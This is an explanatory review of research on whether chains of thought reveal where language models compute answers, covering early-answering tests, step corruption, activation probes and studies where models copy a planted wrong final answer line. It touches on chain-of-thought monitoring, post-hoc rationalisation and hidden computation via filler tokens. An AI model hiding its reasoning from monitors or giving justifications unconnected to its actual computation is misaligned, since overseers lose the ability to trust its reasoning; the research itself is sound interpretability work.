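# Does a chain of thought show where a language model computes its answer? Early commitment and the reading of answer text

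## Two questions about when an answer is settled

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting models with phrases like "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before they answer. The chain tends to raise accuracy on problems with several steps, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Some safety proposals treat it as a partial record. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend automated monitors that read chains for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warn that chains don't fully represent a model's reasoning.

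Whether a chain of thought shows where an answer came from depends on two questions that are easily confused. The first is when the answer became settled as the model was writing. The second is what in the finished text determines the answer that a reader, either the same model or another one, produces from it.

### How a transformer writes a chain

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which typically write one token at a time. For each token, a transformer runs one forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a fixed stack of layers. Every layer computes a list of numbers, called an internal state or activation, for every token position. The final layer's state at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.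 Each state is computed from the layer below, at its own position and all earlier ones, so the computation of every later token can use the question and everything written since.

During a pass, information moves up through the layers and cannot move back down, so a fixed stack can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues explain that a model can get around this limit by writing tokens, because each token produced at the top of the stack is fed back in at the bottom on the next pass. The chain works as a memory for intermediate results.

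*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit directly. The researchers trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members, where each product builds on the one before. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer model kept the running product right for about 8 elements, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. Models that wrote down every running product answered correctly at all lengths tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced those products with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, the level expected from guessing among 60 options.

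Chains matter for ordinary models on ordinary problems too. In the same study, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) reports results on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent of the problems with a chain and 8.7 percent when told to give only the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2 percent with a chain and 19.8 percent without one.

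The chain can therefore contribute to the answer, but nothing in the architecture forces the answer to come from it. The model generates the final answer as a few more tokens, with both the question and the chain as input. If the problem is easy enough, it can work out the answer from the question alone. It can also finish the calculation from the last step, or copy a sentence that already states the result. When He et al. shuffled the sentences of finished chains, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. Their explanation is that the model only needs to find the sentence that contains the answer. An answer can also contradict its own chain. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when a reasoning model under adversarial pressure first switched to a wrong answer, its trace was still correct about half the time.

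### Generation time and consumption time

Take a small problem. A grower packs 4 crates with 15 apples each, throws away 12 bruised apples and splits the rest equally between 2 shops. How many apples does each shop get? A model might write three steps and an answer line:

- 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed.
- 60 − 12 = 48 apples left.
- 48 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop.
- The answer is 24.

The question about generation time, the period in which the model is writing these lines, is at what point 24 became the answer. The model may have settled on 24 in one pass over the question, with the three steps only spelling out that result. Or it may have been unable to produce 24 until it had written 48. A researcher can stop the model before the first step and again after each step, asking for the answer each time.

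"Settled" needs a strict reading here. Suppose the model replies 24 after the first step, 48 after the second and 24 again after the third. It hit the right number early, but the number did not hold. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by placing commitment at the earliest point from which the forced answer is correct at that point and at every later one. On that definition the model in the example commits after the third step. (The definition counts correct answers. A model can also commit early to a wrong one, and then the thing to track is agreement with its own final answer.)

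Consumption time is when a model reads a chain already in its context to produce or judge an answer. To test what the model relies on then, the researcher leaves the three steps alone and changes the last line to "The answer is 27". A model that relies on the steps should still reply 24, while one that relies on the last line will reply 27. The steps and the last line agree in an unedited chain, so without this edit a correct reply doesn't show which one the model relied on.

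The split between the two times comes from Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Both belong to any normal use of a model, which writes its chain and then reads it back to give the answer, and a finding about one does not settle the other. That leaves four combinations, which would look like this on the apple problem:

| | Follows the answer text | Does not follow the answer text |
|---|---|---|
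| **Settled early** | Replies 24 before any step is written; replies 27 after reading the altered chain | Replies 24 before any step is written; still replies 24 after reading the altered chain |
| **Not settled early** | Replies 24 only once the steps are there; replies 27 after reading the altered chain | Replies 24 only once the steps are there; still replies 24 after reading the altered chain |

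Experiments have found something close to a model that settles early and then follows the altered line. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether statements about historical events contained an anachronism. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers, so the models hardly needed their reasoning. Yet when the researchers supplied a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore treat forming an answer and later overriding it as separate matters. Because the misleading chains altered both the reasoning and the conclusion, the result shows that the models followed the chain, but not which part of it changed their answers.

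Garcia reports that small Qwen models settle late on GSM8K and follow the answer text. They could almost never give the right answer after one step, but they often repeated a wrong last line placed under correct steps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never repeated the wrong line. That model might belong in the bottom right cell of the table, where the steps supply the answer and the last line does not displace it. But it already solved 30 percent of the problems with no chain, and Garcia ran the stop-and-ask test only on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the larger model's behaviour during generation is unmeasured.

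If a model settles on its answer early and then ignores the altered line, it is hard to tell why from these two tests alone. The model may have checked the steps and found that they lead to 24, or it may not have used the chain at all. Altering the steps as well would help distinguish these cases.

### Tests that edit the text

Two of the standard tools need nothing but the ability to edit the text and see how the model responds.

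In **forced answering**, the researcher cuts the chain at some point and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points gives a curve of how often the forced answer matches the one the model gives after its full chain. With multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also track the model's confidence by recording the probability of each option.

**Corrupting steps** means replacing part of a chain with something wrong but well formed, then checking whether the answer changes. Garcia, for example, swaps plus for minus and raises numbers by one in the first, middle or last third of the chain. The conflict test with the altered last line is a special case that corrupts only the stated answer and leaves the reasoning intact. Its usual measure is the followed-wrong rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the planted answer.

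In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave both tests the form that later work builds on. They sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. A typical chain had about four sentences. In the truncation test, which they called early answering, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there before answering.

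The results varied widely by task. On three sets of grade-school science questions, the chain changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60 percent of the time. Adding mistakes to the chain produced almost the same ranking of tasks. The chain might make so little difference on the science questions because the model can often answer them without it. On the easiest science set, the model scored 96 percent with or without a chain. On AQuA, the chain raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent.

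Usefulness explains only part of the pattern. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the chain raised accuracy by about one point, yet answers were more sensitive to the text than on any other task except AQuA. A chain can evidently change many answers with little overall gain in accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems of controlled difficulty, larger models also relied less on the chain, and models of a given size relied on it less for easier sums.

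Lanham and colleagues used "post-hoc reasoning" to mean reasoning produced after the conclusion is guaranteed, and credited the term to a 2017 paper by Holzinger and colleagues on explainable AI in medicine. Later papers use it with slightly different meanings. Cox and colleagues apply it when the answer is determined before the chain begins. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for reasoning that justifies a predetermined conclusion, and produces a clear example by training a model on prompts that give away the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning towards it. All three uses concern generation time, so they leave open whether the model would switch to 27 on reading a different last line.

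The 2023 tests do not cleanly separate the two times either. After a mistake was inserted, the model wrote the rest of the chain itself. If the answer did not change, the new text may have corrected the error, or the model may have ignored the text when answering. Garcia later re-ran a similar corruption test on chains that end in an answer line, which raises a further problem about the position of the stated answer.

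In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with strings of dots to test whether extra tokens alone would help the model compute, and found no gain in accuracy. That finding is now out of date. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, reports that meaningless filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent on a set of fairly easy competition problems. Newer models can do at least some useful computation that does not appear in the visible text. The gain is modest and compatible with the limit on sequential steps, because filler gives a model more positions to compute in without adding layers.

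### Tools that reach the internal states

Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to understand the model's real internal reasoning, which they named as a key limitation. Three other tools work directly on the model's internal states, so they require access to its activations.

**An activation probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, here the final answer, from internal states. In the simplest kind, Cox and colleagues take the state at the last token before the reasoning starts, average it over the questions the model goes on to answer "yes", and subtract the average for "no":

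$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The closer a new state points in the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". In long traces, no single token reliably carries the answer, so *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses attention probes, which pool the states of many tokens with learned weights. If a probe succeeds, the answer is decodable, meaning predictable from the states, but the model might not use that information. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also cautions that a probe may only be picking up the words about to be written.

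**Steering** tests whether such a direction has any influence. During generation the researcher adds a multiple of it to the internal state $x$ at a chosen layer,

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w,$$

and watches whether the answer changes. A large enough push in any direction can derail a model, so Cox and colleagues compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length at right angles to $w$.

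**Activation patching** replaces internal states in one run with states saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carried enough information to change the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues apply the method to chains of thought. They take the state at a single token of a written chain, insert it into a run where the model must answer the same question directly, and check whether the model now answers correctly.

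Forced answering and step corruption work through text, while probes, steering and patching read or change internal states. But "probe" can also mean a text-based test. Garcia uses "generation-time probes" for tests that stop the model and ask for its answer, which is forced answering. The probes of Cox and of Boppana are classifiers trained on activations. A claim that "probes" found an answer early, or failed to, can therefore rest on either kind of evidence, and readers have to check the method section to see which.

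## When the last line contradicts the steps

Editing a finished chain of thought shows which parts of the text affect the model's reply. Researchers often infer that the model computes its answer at those steps. Garcia argues that this inference fails for chains that end with an answer line, which are very common in benchmarks. Damaging the end of such a chain changes the stated answer as well as the last reasoning step, so a large drop in accuracy may show only that the model reads the stated answer.

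### Three versions of one chain

Most of Garcia's experiments use the word problems of GSM8K and give the model a finished solution together with the question. On the apple problem, the three main versions would look like this:

| Version | Text of the chain |
|---|---|
| Standard | 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed. 60 − 12 = 48 apples left. 48 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop. **The answer is 24.** |
| Conflicting | 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed. 60 − 12 = 48 apples left. 48 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop. **The answer is 27.** |
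| Stripped | 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed. 60 − 12 = 48 apples left. 48 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop. |

In some stripped versions, Garcia replaces the answer line with a filler sentence, such as "The calculation above gives the result." The three calculations are the same in every version. Stripping removes only the sentence that labels 24 as the answer, so 24 still appears in the stripped chain as the result of the last calculation.

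### What damage to the end of a chain measures

In the corruption test, Garcia damages every step in one third of the chain. GSM8K solutions are short, so the last third is often only a line or two, including the answer line. Raising the number in that line by one turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". Garcia wanted to test whether the last steps matter, but this edit also gives the model a wrong answer.

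Accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, shows how much this changes the result:

| Chain | Undamaged | First third damaged | Middle third damaged | Last third damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (100 problems) | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% |
| Answer line removed (300 problems) | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% |

When the answer line is removed, the accuracy lost by damaging the last third of the steps falls from 0.76 (first row) to 0.04 (second row). Of the 300 problems, 18 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The largest loss, about 0.06, now comes from damaging the middle third. The first row alone would suggest that the model computes its answer in the last steps, but the second row doesn't support that.

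Garcia's headline figure is a 19-fold reduction, which is 0.76 divided by 0.04. This ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining loss is 0.8 to 7.2 points, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 11 to 95. The reported p-value of 0.022 is for a test of whether the remaining 4-point loss differs from zero, so it doesn't measure the size of the reduction. Garcia also describes the comparison as matched on 300 problems, but the 0.76 is the same as the result from the 100-problem set. It is safer to say that the loss shrank by about 72 points, a change too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

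Some of the drop in sensitivity could come from having less mathematics left to damage. Without its answer line, the last third of a short chain may hold one calculation and a filler sentence with no numbers. The conflict test, described below, avoids this problem because it changes only the stated answer.

Other models give a mixed picture:

- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, repeats the pattern on 100 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Damage to the last third cut accuracy from 69 to 6 percent when chains ended in a boxed answer, and from 54 to 51 percent when they did not.
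- **Qwen 2.5-14B** lost 17 points on standard chains and 2 on stripped ones. Garcia gives this as an 8.5-fold ratio, but its denominator is a net change of two problems in a hundred.
- **Qwen 2.5-7B** is harder to interpret. Stripping alone lowered its accuracy from 61 to 27 percent, and damaging the last third then raised it to 39 percent. Garcia falls back on the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats. On those, the damage cost 97 points with the answer line and 11 without it. Garcia treats this as secondary evidence, because the selection depends on the results.
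- **Qwen3-8B**, from the next Qwen generation, lost nothing at any position on standard chains and about 3 points on stripped ones. Garcia counts this as support. But if damage to a standard chain has no effect, there is no inflated sensitivity for stripping to remove.

Garcia also wrote 60 synthetic problems whose early steps extract the relevant quantities and whose closing steps do not restate the answer. On these, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, fell from 80 to 3 percent when the first third of the steps was wrong, but only to 70 percent when the last third was. Garcia takes this as further evidence that sensitivity depends on where the answer text is. That seems wrong, because the first third of these chains contains the inputs, not the answer. The simpler reading is that the model uses the steps when no sentence states the result.

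Adding a correct answer line to the same 60 chains raised accuracy from 17 to 57 percent. Adding a wrong one lowered accuracy to zero, and the model followed the wrong line 62 percent of the time.

### Studies that disagree about which step matters

The position of the stated answer may help explain why published studies disagree about which errors do the most harm. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that late errors are worst. On GSM8K with Qwen 2.5-7B, a wrong number at the last of four steps cut accuracy by 52 percent, compared with 15 percent at the second step. The paper attributes this to models becoming more committed to their line of reasoning as they go. But the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the final answer, so an error there also changes the answer stated in the chain.

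*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the first step is the most fragile. When the correct answer appeared in the first step, the experiment replaced it with a number that was off by 1 or 10. Despite their disagreement, both studies found a large effect where they changed a value that gives the answer, which fits Garcia's account well.

A third result shows that a position effect can also reflect the mix of problems, even when nobody has changed an answer line. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), early errors carried through to the answer most often, 33.5 percent of the time against 22.5 percent for late ones. Much of this difference depends on other factors that vary with position. Among errors with three or four steps still to come, the rates were 29 percent for early errors, 23 percent for middle ones and 31 percent for late ones. *From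 Decorative to Load-Bearing* identifies task difficulty as the dominant factor. Its late cases with few steps left came disproportionately from short chains on hard tasks.

### The re-run of the 2023 protocol, and three checks

Garcia presents the 3B comparison as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' corruption protocol, and says that removing the answer line reverses the conclusion from "the last steps matter most" to "no single position dominates".

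The re-run fairly demonstrates the problem, but it does not repeat the original experiment exactly. Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K, and their model wrote the rest of the chain itself after the inserted mistake. In their printed example, the mistake changes 24 percent to 20 percent. The model then reaches 6 percent, which is not an option, and settles on 4.67 percent. The model wrote that wrong answer line itself as a result of the mistake, whereas Garcia's edit inserts a wrong answer line directly. Lanham and colleagues' main comparisons were between tasks and model sizes, and did not rank positions in the chain.

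The truncation test by Lanham and colleagues looks more likely to be affected by the stated answer. The sample chain in their paper ends with "The correct answer is choice (D)", so cutting the last sentence also removes the answer. On AQuA, the algebra task, they found that the model's answers seldom matched its final one before the last two steps, and they took this as a sign that little of the reasoning was post-hoc. Some of the late rise in matching answers could come from the answer sentence. Repeating the test on chains without that sentence would show how much.

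Garcia proposes three prerequisites for any corruption study:

1. **A question-only control.** The model must do significantly better with the chain than with the question alone. Otherwise it may be ignoring the chain, and robustness to damage means nothing.
2. **Format characterisation.** The researcher records where the chains state the final answer, and flags the risk if it is always in the same place.
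3. **An all-position sweep.** The researcher damages the beginning, middle and end separately and reports all the results.

These checks take little work, but they would not have caught the problem on their own. The standard 3B chains easily pass the first, with 97 percent accuracy against 6 percent from the question alone, and Garcia swept all three positions, yet the result was still misleading. Running the sweep again without the answer line exposed the problem. Garcia recommends this rerun as part of applying the protocol, and it should arguably be a fourth prerequisite.

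The filler also needs checking. When Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the number in 94 of 100 replies. Strict scoring would have made what was mostly a formatting quirk look like a collapse in reasoning.

### Crossing the steps with the answer line

The ablation shows that the answer line matters, but not how much the steps still count when it is there. To find out, Garcia combined right and wrong steps with right and wrong answer lines. Accuracy came out as follows, with 300 problems per cell for the smaller model and 150 for the larger:

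| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

A correct answer line makes up for bad steps almost completely, much more than correct steps make up for a bad answer line. Garcia concludes that the answer text is primary and estimates the effect of the steps at 1 to 5 points.

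That estimate is too low because it comes only from the top two rows. The answer line is correct there, and the models score close to 100 percent whether or not the steps are correct, so correct steps can barely raise accuracy. In the bottom two rows, correct steps raise accuracy from 2 to 40 percent in one model and from 5 to 35 percent in the other. Averaged over all four cells at 3B, a correct answer line raises accuracy by about 77 points and correct steps raise it by about 22. The answer line has by far the stronger influence, but the steps also affect the small models' accuracy.

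### How often models follow the wrong line

The conflict test applies the third row of that table, correct steps followed by a wrong answer line, to more models. Garcia's main results are a followed-wrong rate of 0.63 for Qwen 2.5-3B, 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B and 0.01 for Qwen 2.5-32B. Taken at face value, the tendency to follow the wrong answer line peaks at 7 billion parameters and nearly disappears at 32 billion.

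But these runs do not all use the same closing statement. Some use the plain answer line and others a more forceful version, which Garcia calls the strong suffix. Separating the two gives a clearer comparison:

| Model | Plain answer line | Strong suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.01 | |
| Qwen3-8B | | 0.73 |
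| Qwen3-14B | | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.30 | |
| Mistral-7B | | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.98 | |

Each plain-line figure comes from 100 problems, and the strong-suffix figures come from 100 to 500. On the plain line, the Qwen 2.5 rate falls from 0.59 at 7 billion parameters to 0.06 at 14 billion, a drop too large to be noise. The further drop to 0.01 at the next size up might be noise, since it is a difference of only five problems in 100.

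The other families make it hard to name a size at which the problem ends. Phi-4 has about as many parameters as Qwen 2.5-14B but followed the plain wrong line five times as often. Qwen3-14B is newer than Qwen 2.5-14B but followed the wrong answer more than twice as often on the strong suffix. Both Qwen generations improve with size, but training evidently matters too, so parameter count alone isn't enough to predict a model's behaviour.

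Garcia checked whether the 32B model resists the wrong line only because it can solve some of the problems without a chain. On the 70 of 100 problems that it could not solve that way, the model still followed the wrong line only once and was right 93 percent of the time, so it must have been getting the answer from the steps.

The followed-wrong rate of 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B ignores the sign of the model's answers. The model often wrote the planted number with a minus sign, for example −520 for 520, and the rate falls to 0.30 if only exact matches count. Ignoring the sign seems reasonable, because the digits are those of the planted answer and the model gave the correct answer on none of the 200 problems under either scoring rule.

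But the same correction also raises the 7B model's accuracy on chains with no answer line from 32 to 99 percent. In the ablation, the same model scored only 27 percent without the line, and Garcia concluded that it needed the line on 121 problems. If sign errors caused some of those failures, the model depended less on the answer line than the ablation suggests.

### Could the model have used the steps?

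A model overrides its reasoning only if it could have reached the right answer from the steps. The evidence that Qwen 2.5-3B could do this is mixed. Its accuracy without an answer line was 96 percent in the ablation, between 61 and 75 percent with three other filler sentences, and 58 percent in a separate test on 200 problems. In that last test, adding a strong wrong suffix produced a followed-wrong rate of 0.87, so the model would have got at least some of those problems wrong anyway.

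The best evidence comes from a test that varied where the wrong answer appeared. Garcia took 100 chains, removed the answer line and put a wrong answer in a "Context:" header before the question. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 2 percent of cases and gave the right one in 94 percent. When the wrong answer was at the end of the chain instead, the model repeated it in 59 percent of cases and gave the right one in 41 percent. The model could get the answer from the steps, but a wrong last line still changed more than half of its replies.

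Commonsense questions give weaker evidence that models follow the last line over the steps than the main result suggests. Garcia wrote 150 items with answers in words, such as "grateful". Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong conclusion at a rate of 0.76, and the 7B model at 0.66, so the models are not merely copying digits. But when Garcia deleted the conclusion and kept the reasoning, the 3B model answered only 35 percent of the items correctly, compared with 82 percent for the full chain. For most items the steps apparently didn't determine the answer, so they gave the model little reason to reject the wrong conclusion.

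Garcia also tested whether a model relies more on its own steps than on supplied ones. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 300 problems, and Garcia kept the 147 chains that reached the right answer and changed the answer line in each. The followed-wrong rate was 0.69, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.63 for supplied chains. The model was still reading edited chains, however. In ordinary use, it writes the answer line itself, and that line will usually agree with the steps above it.

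### Why the last line wins

Garcia leaves three explanations open:

- **Instruction-following.** Training as an assistant may have taught the models to treat a stated final answer as authoritative.
- **Format completion.** The models may have learned that the number after "the answer is" is the one to output, whatever comes before it.
- **Recency.** The models may give most weight to whichever answer-bearing text came last.

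The first explanation looks unlikely to be the main cause. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version. In this pair at least, instruction training seems to have weakened the tendency.

The position of the wrong answer affects how often the model follows it. In another test with 500 problems per condition, the followed-wrong rate was 0.39 with the wrong answer at the end of the chain, 0.05 at the beginning and 0.01 in the middle. But this evidence can't separate the effect of recency from that of format. Correct answers also helped far less when Garcia moved them, with accuracy falling from 94 percent at the end to 15 percent at the beginning, so the unusual layout itself may have disrupted the model. The header test has a similar weakness, because a number labelled as context before the question is further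 away but also no longer looks like the conclusion of the reasoning.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, separates the two more cleanly. This study appeared in the same month as Garcia's and found much the same behaviour in even smaller models. Liu kept a wrong number at the end of GSM8K chains and varied the words around it. The share of replies that copied the number was:

| Wording at the end of the chain | Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
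|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 89% | 88% |
| "Actually it should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

The models seem to pick up the last number that reads like an answer, which combines Garcia's second and third explanations. If only recency mattered, all four rows would be about equal. If the models were only completing a fixed template, the second row should be much lower than the first.

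With correct steps and a wrong final number, the Qwen model was right 8 percent of the time in Liu's tests. Accuracy rose to 40 percent when Liu cut the chain just before it first stated the result, leaving the model to do the remaining calculation. With no chain, it was 11 percent. So the model could finish the calculation from the earlier steps in many cases, but mostly did not when it had a number to copy. The gain was smaller for Llama, from 8 to 18 percent, and for Google's Gemma 2-2B, from 1 to 6 percent.

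The two studies' results differ for the next larger models, those with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Liu reports that models of this size reject at least 70 percent of unfamiliar wrong numbers, while nearly all of Garcia's followed the wrong line most of the time. This might be because Liu's test adds the wrong number after a chain that has already stated the correct answer, so the model can copy that answer instead. Garcia's test replaces the correct answer line.

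### Larger models, and room to write

Garcia did not test models above 32 billion parameters, explaining that the system prompts of commercial models often prevent this kind of controlled edit. Cui, Hooi and colleagues had earlier tried a similar edit in *Process or Result?* (2025). They took reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in the end results of its calculations and gave the text to several reasoning models as "your previous thought".

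In one multiplication of two large numbers, R1 wrote out new working and reached the correct final pair of numbers to add, but then gave the planted total, which was wrong by exactly one million. On a set of word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, where 1 means the model adopted the altered result and 0.5 means it resisted completely. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50.

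There were only six word problems, and R1 stopped without answering some of them, so these scores are weak evidence of how often models make this mistake. Still, they show that a model far larger than 32 billion parameters could adopt a wrong result placed after correct working. The errors were harder to spot than Garcia's. Cui and colleagues found that models caught them more often when more digits were wrong.

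Letting a model write before it answers can make it much less likely to follow a false last line. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, added false conclusions to the end of reasoning traces. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed a bare false conclusion 77 percent of the time when it had to answer at once, and 23 percent when it could write an explanation first. Garcia asked for the answer straight after the chain, so those tests probably show the tendency to follow the last line near its strongest.

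Xiong and colleagues also compared three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same Qwen base. Answering at once, they followed the bare conclusion 40, 24 and 12 percent of the time, which is more evidence that training matters at a fixed size. (Some reasoning models resist planted text even when it is right. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), models given a correct solution partway through their reasoning almost always went on to a wrong answer.)

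A model that resists a bare false statement may still follow one supported by an argument. When Xiong and colleagues added a plausible argument for the false conclusion, the rate at which the 7B model followed it fell from 77 to 39 percent, but the distilled 32B model's rate rose from 40 to 63 percent. Garcia's conflict test uses only bare statements, so the near-zero rate for Qwen 2.5-32B may not hold when the chain includes an argument for the wrong answer.

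The most recent models here do well if they can check. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), since revised to cover Google's Gemma 4 models, tested every combination of right and wrong calculations with right and wrong proposed answers, much as Garcia did. Each question required two counts from a table or a list of statements, and one division. The draft showed the two counts and, on a separate line, a proposed answer.

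The smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, wrote a review of up to 64 tokens before answering. It corrected 47 or 48 of the 48 drafts, depending on the review instruction, when the counts were right and the proposed answer was wrong, but only 5 or 6 when the counts were wrong as well. The 31-billion-parameter model, with up to 320 tokens, solved all 72 questions in every combination. It also did so with no draft, so its results don't show that it relied on the written counts. Correct working above a wrong last line clearly helped the smaller model when it was told to check the working and had a few dozen tokens to do so.

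## Arithmetic: the answer appears as the steps are written

The conflict tests measured what small models do with a finished chain. When the same models write their own chain, they seem to need the steps. In several experiments on multi-step arithmetic, a model rarely had its final answer until it had written most of the working.

### Stopping the model after each step

Garcia tested this with forced answering. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own chains for 200 GSM8K problems. Garcia cut each chain after every step and asked for the answer at once, then repeated the test with Qwen 2.5-7B. The share of correct answers was:

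| Chain cut after | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| Full chain | 56% | 49% |

To answer the apple problem correctly after step 1, a model would have to give 24 when the chain includes only the fact that the grower packed 60 apples. Each model answered correctly at this point on 4 of the 200 problems, compared with 3 when it had no chain.

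Garcia turns the curve into an early commitment ratio. For the 3B model it is:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after step 1}}{\text{accuracy after the full chain}} = \frac{0.02}{0.56} \approx 0.036$$

Garcia reports a ratio of 0.035, which matches 4 correct answers after step 1 divided by 113 correct answers at the end. For the 7B model, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.49, or 0.041. Garcia also describes the ratio as the share of eventually correct answers that were already correct after step 1. That share equals 0.035 only if all 4 early answers were still correct at the end. If any of them were wrong by the end, the share is lower.

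The headline claim that early commitment is below 5 percent holds for both estimates, but the 95 percent confidence intervals extend to 8.8 percent for the 3B model and 10 percent for the 7B model. Even these upper limits are a small share of the problems.

A ratio taken after step 1 rules out only commitment by that step. By step 3, the 3B model had reached nearly half of its final accuracy. A model that settled every answer at the third of eight steps would have a ratio near zero, although more than half of each chain would come after the decision. The ratio also misses early commitment to wrong answers, and the 3B model got 44 percent of the problems wrong.

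The accuracies look low. The 7B model got 1.5 percent of the problems right from the question alone in this test, but 5 and 10 percent in two of Garcia's other tests. Different problems, prompts or ways of extracting the answer could explain the gap. This test may understate how often the answer is available early, but even at 10 percent, the answer would not be available early for most problems.

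Garcia ran a second version with 100 known-correct chains in place of the model's own. Accuracy rose from 2 percent with no steps to 5, 27, 53 and 77 percent after one, two, three and four steps, and to 99 percent with the complete chain. Each correct step helped, and the first helped least. Some of the last increase may come from the answer line, which only the complete chain includes. Because the model did not produce the steps, this version measures how well it reads them more than how well it writes them.

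Both tests are behavioural, and a model could hold the answer in its internal states without being able to give it on demand. Garcia did not examine those states, but suggests that activation patching during generation could strengthen the account.

### Reading the variables from the internal states

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did look inside, using problems much simpler than GSM8K. Each problem is a short list of equations in which every variable has a single-digit value. The problems come in five levels:

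| Level | Example | Calculations needed | Variables still unknown when they first appear | Irrelevant equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Three worked examples come before each problem, so the model writes its chain in a fixed format. For the Level 3 example, it copies both equations, writes "B = 5", repeats the equation for A, substitutes 5 to get "A = 1 + 5" and finishes with "A = 6".

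Eight of the nine models solved at least 98 percent of the problems at every level. The ninth, Llama 3.2-3B, fell to 38 percent at Level 5.

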